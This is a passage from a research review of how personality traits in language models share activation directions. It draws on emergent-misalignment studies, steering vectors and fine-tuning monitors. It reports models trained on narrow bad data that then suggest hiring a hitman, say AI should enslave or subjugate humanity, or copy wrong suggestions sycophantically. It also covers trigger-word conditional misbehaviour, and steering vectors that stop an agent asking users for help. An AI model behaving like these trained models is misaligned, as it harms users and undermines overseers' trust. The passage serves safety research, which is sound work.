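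The first principal component of the model's trait vectors explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, precise–vague and factual–exaggerating load heavily on the first component, which Geng and colleagues read as competence. Warm–cold, cruel–kind, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable load on the second, which they read as warmth. They note that these components closely match the two axes from 1968, although their method was not designed to produce this match.

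Two axes do not describe the whole space. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 21 components. Another way to count dimensions is the participation ratio, which uses the variance $\lambda_i$ along each component:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of components equals the total number if they all carry the same variance, and 1 if one component carries all of it. For these traits it is 5.2. Removing the first component from every vector lowered the correlation with the human table only from 0.77 to 0.61. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the other components.

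The choice of characters in the prompts could have exaggerated this result. To elicit cruelty, for example, the prompts named characters whom the volunteers had rated as very cruel. Such characters are often cold and vengeful too, so they could have introduced the human correlations into the vectors. Geng and colleagues checked this on 220 traits. The correlation with the human table was 0.64 when prompts gave only the trait and 0.78 when they also named a character, so most of the match doesn't depend on the characters.

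However, this check is weakest for the traits that matter most to the view. Without a character to play, the model often would not act out the bad end of a scale. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had too few usable examples of the harmful end, and the 220 traits exclude any scale with that problem.

The study covers one small model and includes no causal test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it. Their result is good evidence that a few axes account for much of the variance among traits, but it doesn't show whether pushing the model along one of those axes changes the other traits on it.

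### Narrow bad training and broad misbehaviour

Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer to a causal test, because researchers train a model to do one bad thing and see what else changes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, up from 0%. It advised a user who was tired of their husband to hire a hitman, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

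Training a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports has similar effects. An evaluative axis would explain this, since all three push the model towards the bad end. It would also explain a finding by OpenAI's researchers, cited by Betley and colleagues, that a little further training on harmless examples made models noticeably less misaligned, even when the examples came from a different subject.

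If this explanation is right, models trained on different bad data should move in a common direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) identified a misalignment direction in a model's activations. Betley and colleagues note that removing it can suppress the misaligned behaviour.

Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares fine-tuned copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three copies, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice, moved in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random fine-tunes). But all three kinds of advice were reckless, so the shared direction may represent recklessness rather than badness in general.

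Before fine-tuning the model, Nadaf computed the directions to block during training. This involved running the same answers through the model after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, and taking the difference in activations. The directions for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped far more than expected by chance. Adding them to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length produced none.

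Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning stopped broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it did not remove the spillover alone. A score for how well the model had learned that narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero, though this score uses the same alignment ratings as the test for broad misalignment, so the two are not independent. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, possibly because Nadaf took the directions from the model before fine-tuning, and training could have added others.

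*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four open models before and after misalignment training. Training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, as the good–bad view predicts, and weakened features for the assistant's identity, as the assistant-likeness view predicts. Both changes happened together in these models, so finding one is not evidence against the other. Steering individual features could induce misalignment in up to 62% of responses, or return misaligned models almost to normal.

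The phenomenon is less stable than the headline results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the activations of models under training drifted back and forth regardless of whether the models were becoming more or less aligned, and the researchers suspect that superficial properties of the training data explain part of the misbehaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce a well-known control from Betley and colleagues, in which presenting the insecure code as educational material largely prevented the effect. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational material.

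Other results do point to a change that carries over from the training data to new questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on the evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two shifts. This supports some common direction, but doesn't show that the direction separates good traits from bad.

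The axes may also change during training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a large Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data had less varied internal representations of the characters it was told to play, with the variation concentrated in fewer dimensions. The fine-tuned models also chose extreme ratings more often when answering questionnaires in character. Principal components computed before an edit may therefore describe the edited model poorly.

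### Bad traits that do not rise together

Betley and colleagues' results count against a single good–bad axis, on which all forms of bad behaviour should rise together. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, but misbehaved elsewhere. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Willingness to help with harm and a tendency to cause it unprompted therefore seem partly separate. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar separation in their warm models, which became more sycophantic but refused as often as before.

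Models can also behave badly without describing themselves as bad. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the models that gave harmful answers reported being misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. If one axis controlled both behaviour and self-description, all of these models should have reported being misaligned.

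Personality tests allow a more detailed comparison because they cover many traits at once. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a taste for strategic manipulation) are antisocial traits known together as the Dark Triad. They correlate in humans, and psychologists attribute this to a common "dark core", a tendency to pursue one's own interests regardless of harm to others. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on as few as 36 questionnaire items for these traits. The effects went beyond the training items, and the models shifted on several behavioural measures in ways that closely resembled antisocial people. Since all of this behaviour is antisocial, the spillover could come from a narrower antisocial axis rather than a general axis of good and bad.

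In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) measured the Big Five alongside the Dark Triad. They taught a 120-billion-parameter model that AI systems may behave unsafely in a special context marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with this word in the system prompt. The finished model scored low on all three Dark Triad traits without the word and near the top of the scale with it.

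Among the Big Five traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and neuroticism rose, which fits a move from good to bad. But extraversion, which people generally consider desirable, also rose, and openness hardly changed. A shift towards the undesirable end of a general factor of personality should lower both. Each trait except openness changed in the same direction across five versions of the experiment with different writing styles, so the rise in extraversion is probably not noise.

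This is one of the better tests of the view because it covers traits the researchers were not trying to change. The result supports a large evaluative part plus something else, perhaps boldness, which would suit a speaker who gives risky advice. But the test compares one fine-tuned model with and without the special word, rather than a model before and after training. The model may also have learned parts of the Dark Triad directly, because some of its earlier training documents described AI systems that deceive people or commit sadistic harms.

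### Trade-offs between good values

Most developers want to make a product a little warmer or more careful, not to choose between good and bad traits, so they need to know what they would lose. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) describes the trade-offs in ordinary use. The company sampled 309,815 conversations with three versions of its model Claude and had Claude label which of 339 values each response expressed. It then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and looked for axes that summarise which values appear together.

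The four main axes contrast deference with caution, warmth with rigour, depth with brevity, and candour with execution (meaning a polished, confident result). Both ends of every axis are values people would want in an assistant. Together the four axes explain only 15% of the variation between responses.

None of these axes separates good traits from bad, but the data could hardly have contained one that did. Claude rarely expresses cruelty or contempt in normal conversations. Principal components can only find variation that is present, so an evaluative axis will explain almost nothing if every response is near its good end. The axes also summarise labels for what Claude wrote, not directions in its activations, so they can't show whether an evaluative axis exists inside the model.

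The evidence suggests that a single good–bad axis would be of limited use for predicting the side effects of ordinary edits. In Claude's conversations, responses that expressed warm and encouraging values were less likely to express rigour and accuracy. If traits varied along a single good–bad axis, warmth and accuracy would tend to occur together, since both are good, and if warmth and competence had independent axes, they would be unrelated. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes and agreed more with users who were wrong, which fits the trade-off in Claude's conversations. Among the three versions of Claude, the warmest, Sonnet 4.6, was also the most deferential, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

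If traits load on both axes, two good traits can oppose each other even when each axis separates good from bad. In an invented example, "warm" has a projection of 0.7 on the warmth axis and 0.1 on the competence axis, while "rigorous" has −0.3 and 0.6. The part of their overlap that comes from these axes is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.15, so making the model warmer also makes it slightly less rigorous. Predicting such shifts requires each trait's measured position on the axes, not just whether people approve of it.

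### Traits that would separate the two readings

Geng and colleagues' first component could also measure how closely a persona resembles the assistant. The traits at its desirable end are knowledgeable, diligent, precise and factual, which are roughly the traits companies train chatbots to have. Lu and colleagues' first trait component is ambiguous in the same way. The two studies used different models and lists of traits, so their results can't show whether they found the same axis. Computing the Assistant Axis in Qwen 2.5-7B and taking its cosine with Geng and colleagues' two components would be a first check that needs little compute.

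A better test would use traits on which the two readings differ. The table gives some plausible examples, although researchers would need to measure both properties of each trait before relying on it.

| | Like the assistant | Unlike the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **People judge it good** | patient, conscientious | brave, playful, passionate |
| **People judge it bad** | pedantic, bureaucratic, servile | cruel, petty, bitter |

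Changing a model's playfulness can help show whether the main axis is assistant-likeness or good versus bad. If it is assistant-likeness, making the model more playful moves it away from the assistant and should make it somewhat more cruel and petty. If it is good versus bad, the same edit should make the model less cruel and petty. Making the model more pedantic reverses both predictions, with less cruelty on the first reading and more on the second. Changing patience or cruelty helps little, because both readings predict that raising one lowers the other.

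Existing trait lists contain too few traits, such as playfulness and pedantry, for which people's approval and likeness to the assistant differ. If approval and likeness have a correlation of 0.8 across a list, then in a regression that uses both to predict spillover, the variance of each estimated effect is $1/(1 - 0.8^2)$, or about 2.8 times, what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Adding more traits like patience and cruelty only partly makes up for this, while adding traits like playfulness and pedantry lowers the correlation.

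The evidence so far suggests that there is both a good-bad axis and an assistant-likeness axis. Assistant-likeness can't explain why Lu and colleagues' demon was more harmful than their angel, or why Nadaf's blocking still worked without the overlap with the assistant direction. But enigmatic and dramatic were among the traits farthest from the assistant in Qwen, and neither is especially bad. The rise in extraversion in O'Brien and colleagues' model is also easier to explain as a move away from a calm, methodical assistant than as a move from good to bad.

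Emergent misalignment in base models only partly helps to decide between the readings. Betley and colleagues found that a base version of Qwen, with no assistant training, also became misaligned after learning to write insecure code, and at a higher rate than the post-trained version. The effect therefore does not require a trained assistant. But Lu and colleagues found much the same Assistant Axis in a base model, so a base model could still move along it. Betley and colleagues also had to embed their questions in a coding task to get usable answers from the base model, which makes it harder to distinguish insecure code from broader misbehaviour.

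## The view that traits can be coupled without a shared direction

Two traits can rise together even if their directions have nothing in common. The traits may often appear together in the model's training text, or the reward used in training may have favoured both. Different changes inside the model can also lead it to the same decision. If most spillover arises in these ways, cosines between trait directions will predict it poorly, and removing a few shared axes won't stop it.

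The similarity between two traits' directions sometimes fails to match how the traits are related in behaviour. The nervous and careless vectors in *PERSONA* overlapped heavily, yet steering with one had only a modest effect on the other trait. Hunter and colleagues found that traits with opposite effects on behaviour had directions no more opposed than random pairs, after removing a shift common to all their fine-tuned models. The strongest support for this third view would be large spillover between traits whose directions barely overlap, the reverse of the *PERSONA* result.

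### Five steering vectors and one decision

Yap looked for a separate direction for each of five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, because it sends the token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The traits concern how a model works as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, openness to new approaches and uncertainty) and deference.

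Yap prepared 1,520 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt calls for a lot of a trait and the other for little. For each of five traits, Yap trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two using the features of a sparse autoencoder, then used the autoencoder to convert the classifier's weights into a steering vector in the model's activation space. The largest cosine between any two of the five vectors was 0.086.

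Yap ran 50 tasks under 36 conditions, or 1,800 runs in all. In each task, the model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help. Adding the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 cut these requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The table gives the effect of each vector at this strength, in standard deviations.

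| Vector added | Layer | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 21 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 23 | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 15 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask for help less often, even the one for deference, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that the five vectors mainly change whether the model acts or asks. What it does once it acts still depends on the vector. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls were code execution, while with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches. Adding the autonomy vector only while the model wrote its answer had no effect, so whether it acts or asks seems to be determined while it processes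 the prompt.

The scores exaggerate how much the vectors have in common. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks for help, even if it makes no tool calls, so a model that steering has left unable to do anything would score as highly autonomous. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy, but neither raised tool use significantly, and Yap describes both as suppressing requests for help without replacing them with other actions. The evidence for the other three vectors is more convincing because they raised the number of tool calls by 0.62 to 1.00 standard deviations.

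However, those three vectors come from layers 22, 21 and 15, and Yap acknowledges that a cosine between vectors from different layers means little. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer. Their cosine is −0.065 (the −0.017 quoted earlier compares the classifiers' weights), but the risk vector is one of the two that only suppressed behaviour. The study therefore has no nearly perpendicular pair from the same layer in which both vectors are clearly effective. The low cosines may also result from the method, since Pan and colleagues found far less overlap between directions taken from classifiers than between directions found by contrast.

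The study also lacks a control with other vectors of the same size, which matters because some of its vectors were very large. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations by Yap's measure. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested large vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, only the intended vector had much effect. In a Qwen model, three comparison vectors worked at least as well (0.61 to 0.67 against 0.54 on a normalised scale), although a random vector was much weaker. Yap's five vectors might likewise share an effect that many other vectors of that size would also have.

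Even if all five vectors were perpendicular at a single layer, they could still have a shared axis. A cosine is zero whenever its shared and residual parts cancel. For any number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and any axis $u$ of length one,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u \cdot v_i)^2 \le 1$$

so all $n$ vectors can have a projection of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the same axis. For five vectors the limit is 0.45, which is sizeable. For 240 traits, the number Lu and colleagues used, it would be only 0.06. Nearly perpendicular directions would therefore be strong evidence against a shared axis in a long list of traits, but five are too few.

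### Invented characters with two unrelated behaviours

A more controlled approach is to couple two behaviours that have no natural connection. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three invented characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

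For each character, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 documents describing both behaviours, in forms such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the text, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal. A judge model scored 100 responses for each behaviour.

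Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone brought out the second behaviour in any model. After both steps, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and model. A model fine-tuned to express interest in quantum mechanics wrote that it wanted to subjugate humanity, and one fine-tuned to talk like a rubber duck told users to let their friendships go. Two other judge models scored the same responses and gave nearly the same range.

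Hahm and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen models on behaviours that the documents did not describe, such as loving cats, being interested in chemistry or explaining science like a schoolteacher. The models learned these behaviours perfectly, but the second behaviour appeared in only 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the matching behaviour.

Neither of the two main axes easily explains this contrast. Loving owls is no better or worse than loving cats, and no more or less like a typical assistant, so both kinds of fine-tuning should move the model about equally far along either axis. But only training on owls made it favour acacias. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model predicts the difference, because a speaker who loves owls is more likely to be Acaciawl.

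A shared axis could still have had an effect that the scores missed. Only answers that named the acacia counted, so a model that learned to love cats and then said it loved oaks would have scored zero. Moving away from the assistant persona might make a model more likely to state personal preferences of any kind, while the documents determine which tree it names. The Acaciawl documents also stated the rule behind the contrast, since the researchers' instructions specified that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia.

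Couplings can also form a chain. The researchers added 1,000 documents per character that linked the second behaviour to a third without mentioning the first. These documents described acacia lovers whose favourite city was Gumi in Korea, would-be conquerors of humanity who wanted a vast solar-power structure around the star Polaris, and a companion hostile to friendships that recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates. Fine-tuning on the first behaviour alone then produced the third in 100%, 71% and 64% of responses respectively. A judge model searched all 8,098 documents and found none that attributed the first and third behaviours to the same character.

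If real couplings work this way, a developer could not find them by checking which traits appear together in single documents. The experiment doesn't show how common such couplings are. Half of the text in the first training stage described the invented character, a far larger share than any character would have in ordinary pretraining data. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether realistic mixtures have the same effect.

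The coupling did not always work in both directions. Fine-tuning on the second behaviour brought out the first in 100% of responses for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. Overlap alone would not predict this asymmetry, since it is the same in both directions. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned not to talk like a duck because the examples that discouraged friendships were in a plain voice.

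### Removing the overlap between the two behaviours

The training documents might have coupled the two behaviours by making their directions overlap. Hahm and colleagues tested this by steering the Qwen models that had been trained on the documents but not fine-tuned further. They derived a vector for each behaviour from a contrast, such as loving owls versus loving eagles.

Adding the vector for the first behaviour produced the second in up to 60% of responses for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. In a model that had never seen the documents, the same procedure produced the second behaviour in 0% of responses. The researchers then removed from the first behaviour's vector, $v_A$, its projection onto the second behaviour's vector, $v_B$, leaving a vector perpendicular to $v_B$. This new vector still produced the first behaviour in up to 100% of responses, and the second in up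 to 70% for Acaciawl, 80% for Quanquer and 60% for Ducky. If the overlap between $v_A$ and $v_B$ were the only cause of the coupling, removing it should have eliminated the second behaviour.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each is the highest result from a search over 32 layers and several steering strengths, with ten responses per setting, so 60% to 80% means six to eight responses out of ten. Picking the best of many small samples inflates the result. If the true rate were 30% at each of 100 independent settings, the best one would reach at least seven out of ten about two times in three. The effect is unlikely to be pure noise, because the same search produced no effect in the model that had not seen the documents. But we can't tell from the maxima whether removing the overlap weakened the coupling at typical settings.

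Removing $v_B$ also leaves much of any shared axis in place. In the worked example from the first section, the two traits had projections of 0.6 and 0.5 on the shared axis $u$ and a cosine of 0.44. Subtracting from $v_A$ its overlap with $v_B$ lowers its projection on $u$ only from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.38, or 0.42 after rescaling to length one. About 70% of the push along the shared axis therefore remains, even though this control makes the two vectors exactly perpendicular.

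Whether that remaining push brings out the second behaviour depends on whether the model uses $v_B$ to produce it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector found by contrast need not be the one the model uses. For small edits, the change in the model's output is roughly $Jv$, where $v$ is the steering vector and the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in each activation. If a vector $v_0$ does not change the output ($Jv_0 = 0$), then $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically, even when $v_0$ is long enough to make their cosine similarity low.

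Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the mathematics. For five traits in two models, they compared a contrastive vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either gave scores within about a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on the trait. That could explain the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since vectors that point in largely opposite directions should otherwise push the trait opposite ways.

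The most likely unmeasured direction in Hahm and colleagues' models is one for being Ducky, which may have formed when the models learned about the character. Both the rubber-duck style and the hostility to friendships could lie partly along it. Researchers could look for this direction by prompting the model to play Ducky and then another invented character, taking the difference in activations, and removing that difference from the steering vector as well. Even if the direction exists, it would link only the few behaviours of one character, so it would not support the claim that a few broad axes explain most spillover.

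Developers face much the same practical difficulty either way. Methods that make trait vectors perpendicular, such as the orthogonal directions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* or Pan and colleagues' correction based on the Gram matrix, would probably miss a coupling like Ducky's. Hahm and colleagues prevented the couplings by training the models against the second behaviour before fine-tuning them on the first. The second behaviour then never appeared, while the first still appeared in at least 98% of responses. But this works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to train against.

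### Traits that training rewards together

In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the link between two behaviours comes from what a model learned earlier. It can also come from the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If those answers also tend to show some other trait, that trait becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in a trait's average level, $T$, follows an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection:

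$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The second term covers changes in a given answer's score, and is zero if the score depends only on the answer's text. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 50% to 60%.

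Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer suggested by someone else, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on the trained model. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and at 75% and 90%, two of three did.

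The questions appear to have had four options, so copying a suggestion beats guessing only if suggestions are right more than a quarter of the time. Sycophancy spread only in conditions where copying beat guessing. The starting model, the arithmetic and the reward rule were the same in every condition, so the geometry of the starting model can't by itself explain why sycophancy spread in only some of them.

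This doesn't rule out shared axes, because training may have moved the model in a different direction in each condition. The equation is compatible with both explanations, since it holds whatever the reason a trait and the reward go together, including a shared axis. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to explain changes after they happen, not to predict them. The experiment does show that knowing a model was "trained for correctness" is not enough to predict the side effects. Predicting them also requires knowing what else the rewarded answers had in common.

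### Axes that form after the edited layer

Defenders of shared axes can reply that two directions may be perpendicular at the layer where researchers edit the model but become similar in later layers. Suppose $v_A = 0.6u + 0.8r_A$ and $v_B = 0.6u + 0.8r_B$, with $r_A \cdot r_B = -0.5625$. The shared part of the cosine is 0.36 and the residual part is −0.36, so the vectors are perpendicular. If later layers multiply the component along $u$ by five and leave the rest unchanged, the vectors become $3u + 0.8r_A$ and $3u + 0.8r_B$, and their cosine is 0.90.

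Research on how models refuse requests makes this plausible. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that steering vectors with cosines of just 0.10 to 0.42 worked through largely the same later parts of the model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), intervening on one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly later layers represented the other. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports similar evidence for sycophancy in a small Llama model, where quite different steering vectors could produce activations close to those from a prompt. Yap's results may be another example, since the five vectors all affect the decision to act or ask and could do so through one axis that represents that decision.

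However, finding a shared direction near the last layer does very little to prove this reply, because any two edits that change the same words in the output must have some common effect by the time the model chooses those words. To count as evidence, the direction would need to appear earlier and be the same for many traits. Accepting the reply also makes shared axes much less useful, because we could no longer use overlaps measured at a middle layer, where Lu and colleagues took their vectors, to predict which traits an edit will move.

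A researcher could test the reply directly on Hahm and colleagues' models. She would remove the acacia direction from the owl vector, run the same text with and without steering by that vector, and subtract the activations at each later layer. If the acacia direction reappears in the differences, she could delete it from every later layer while the model answers. If the model then stops naming acacias, that would support the reply. If it keeps naming them, the link would have to depend on something other than that direction.

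## Whether a large first component reflects character or a shift common to all directions

A set of trait directions can have a large first component for reasons unrelated to character. If researchers find each direction by comparing responses under an instruction to show the trait with responses under no instruction, every direction contains both the trait and the general effect of such instructions. Principal-component analysis may pick out that shared effect, and researchers might still give the component a psychological label based on the traits at its two ends.

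### How a constant overlap produces a first component

If $K$ directions of length one have the same cosine $c$ between every pair, their Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. In an uncentred analysis, which does not subtract the average, each component's share of the variance is an eigenvalue of this matrix divided by $K$. An eigenvector is a column of numbers that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.

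A column of ones is an eigenvector here. Every row of the matrix adds up to $1 + (K-1)c$, so that is its stretch factor. Any column whose entries add up to zero stretches by $1-c$ instead, and there are $K-1$ independent columns of this sort. If $c$ is positive, the first component's share is therefore

$$\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}$$

If seven directions have cosines of only 0.3 with each other, the first component's share is (1 + 6 × 0.3)/7, or 40%, and each of the other six components gets 10%. As the number of directions grows, the first component's share approaches the cosine $c$, so it would be about 30% for 240 such directions. The extraction method alone can change this share greatly. The first component of Pan and colleagues' four value directions would carry 78% to 89% with the cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 they got from contrast methods, but at most 40% with the cosines below 0.20 they got from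 classifiers.

This component points along the average of the directions, and they all have the same projection on it. Subtracting the average makes these projections zero, so the component disappears. In the example with seven directions, six components remain, each with 17% of the variance. A constant common shift can therefore produce the first component only in an uncentred analysis.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show that shared shifts occur in practice. They built steering vectors for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by comparing an instruction to apply each theory with a neutral one. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished the two theories, equivalent to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the vectors. The shared remainder resembled the effect of asking for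 an unnamed ethical framework more than that of adding filler text of the same length.

Steering with either vector also had nearly the same effect on the scores for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, whereas naming a theory in the prompt separated those scores by three quarters of a point to a full point on scales from 0 to 1. At the lower steering strength, a fifth to more than half of the paired responses were identical word for word. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, overlapped much less and did steer towards different tones. The size of the shared part therefore depends on the traits, and researchers need to measure it for each list of traits.

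### What centring leaves behind

Centring removes a common shift completely only if every direction contains the same amount of it. If direction $i$ contains $t_i m$, where $m$ is the shift and $t_i$ its strength, subtracting the average leaves $(t_i - \bar{t})\,m$. When the strengths vary widely, this remainder can still dominate the first component.

Rescaling vectors to length one can make a component they share equally vary in size between them. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small Qwen model impossible coding tasks, followed by feedback in one of eight emotional styles. Compared with the calm style, the other seven shifted the activations by distances of 24 to 41. If all seven shifts contained the same component, dividing each shift by its length would make that component 1.7 times as large in the shortest shift as in the longest. Centring would then remove only some of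 it.

Centring can remove a real axis as well as an artefact. With two-pole scales, such as warm–cold, the result also depends on which pole researchers put first. Reversing a scale reverses its vector, which doesn't affect an uncentred analysis but changes the average that centring subtracts. Suppose the seven directions above are scales that all run from bad to good, and their overlap of 0.3 comes from a real good–bad axis. Centring removes that axis and leaves no component above 17%. If three of the scales are reversed, most of the axis cancels out of the average, so it survives centring and the first component carries 44%.

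An average cosine can mislead in the same way, because large positive and negative overlaps can cancel to an average near zero. *VIAS* (2026), a study of steering several values at once, therefore also reports the average absolute cosine and the effective rank, $(\mathrm{tr}\,G)^2/\mathrm{tr}(G^2)$, where $G$ is the Gram matrix and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal. The effective rank is the participation ratio for uncentred directions of length one. It is 4.5 for seven directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3, and reversing any of the directions leaves it unchanged.

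### Seven traits tracked through 48 fine-tuning runs

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough checks on a dominant component. They wanted a way to notice when fine-tuning is making a model broadly misaligned, without repeatedly testing its behaviour. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

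Each trait's direction comes from five system prompts that embody the trait and five that contradict it, each paired with 30 questions. This gives 150 activations per pole, taken at the last token before the model answers. The direction is the difference between the two poles' average activations, rescaled to length one. The seven directions form two clusters. Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility overlap, with average cosines of 0.24 to 0.38 depending on the model. Power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence also overlap in three of the models, but in Qwen their average cosine is only 0.01. Cosines between the clusters are negative, averaging −0.20 to −0.45.

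Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, with three random seeds each, for 48 runs. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary school mathematics. After each run, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, projected the average onto the seven directions and subtracted the original model's values to get a drift vector of seven numbers. They divided each vector by the typical size of that model's activations, which differs about 80-fold between models.

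The first component of the 48 drift vectors explained 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness and helpfulness had the largest weights on it, and power-seeking had a weight of the opposite sign. Fine-tuning moved the models away from harmlessness and helpfulness and towards power-seeking, which looks like a move along an evaluative axis.

However, overlapping trait directions would produce a large first component even if fine-tuning moved the models at random. For example, if two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6, random drift tends to raise or lower both scores together. The sum of the scores then has four times the variance of their difference (the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1.6 and 0.4), so the first component explains 80% of the variance.

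Whitening corrects for this. For the two traits, it splits each drift vector into a part where both scores change equally and a part where they change by equal and opposite amounts. It divides the first part by √1.6 and the second by √0.4, then adds them back together. When the principal-component analysis is rerun, random drift gives each component 50% of the variance, so a component that is still large must come from the drift itself. With seven traits, the same steps use the seven eigenvectors of the Gram matrix $G$, and the formula is $\tilde{\Delta} = G^{-1/2}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the drift vector.

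As a second control, Nghiem and colleagues replaced the change in activations in every run with a random vector of the same length. They projected these vectors onto the seven traits as before and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. As a third control, they analysed the changes in the full activation space, without projecting them onto the traits. The table gives the first component's share in each case. For random drift, this is the share exceeded in only 5% of the repetitions.

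| Model | Seven trait scores | After whitening | Random drift | Full activation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
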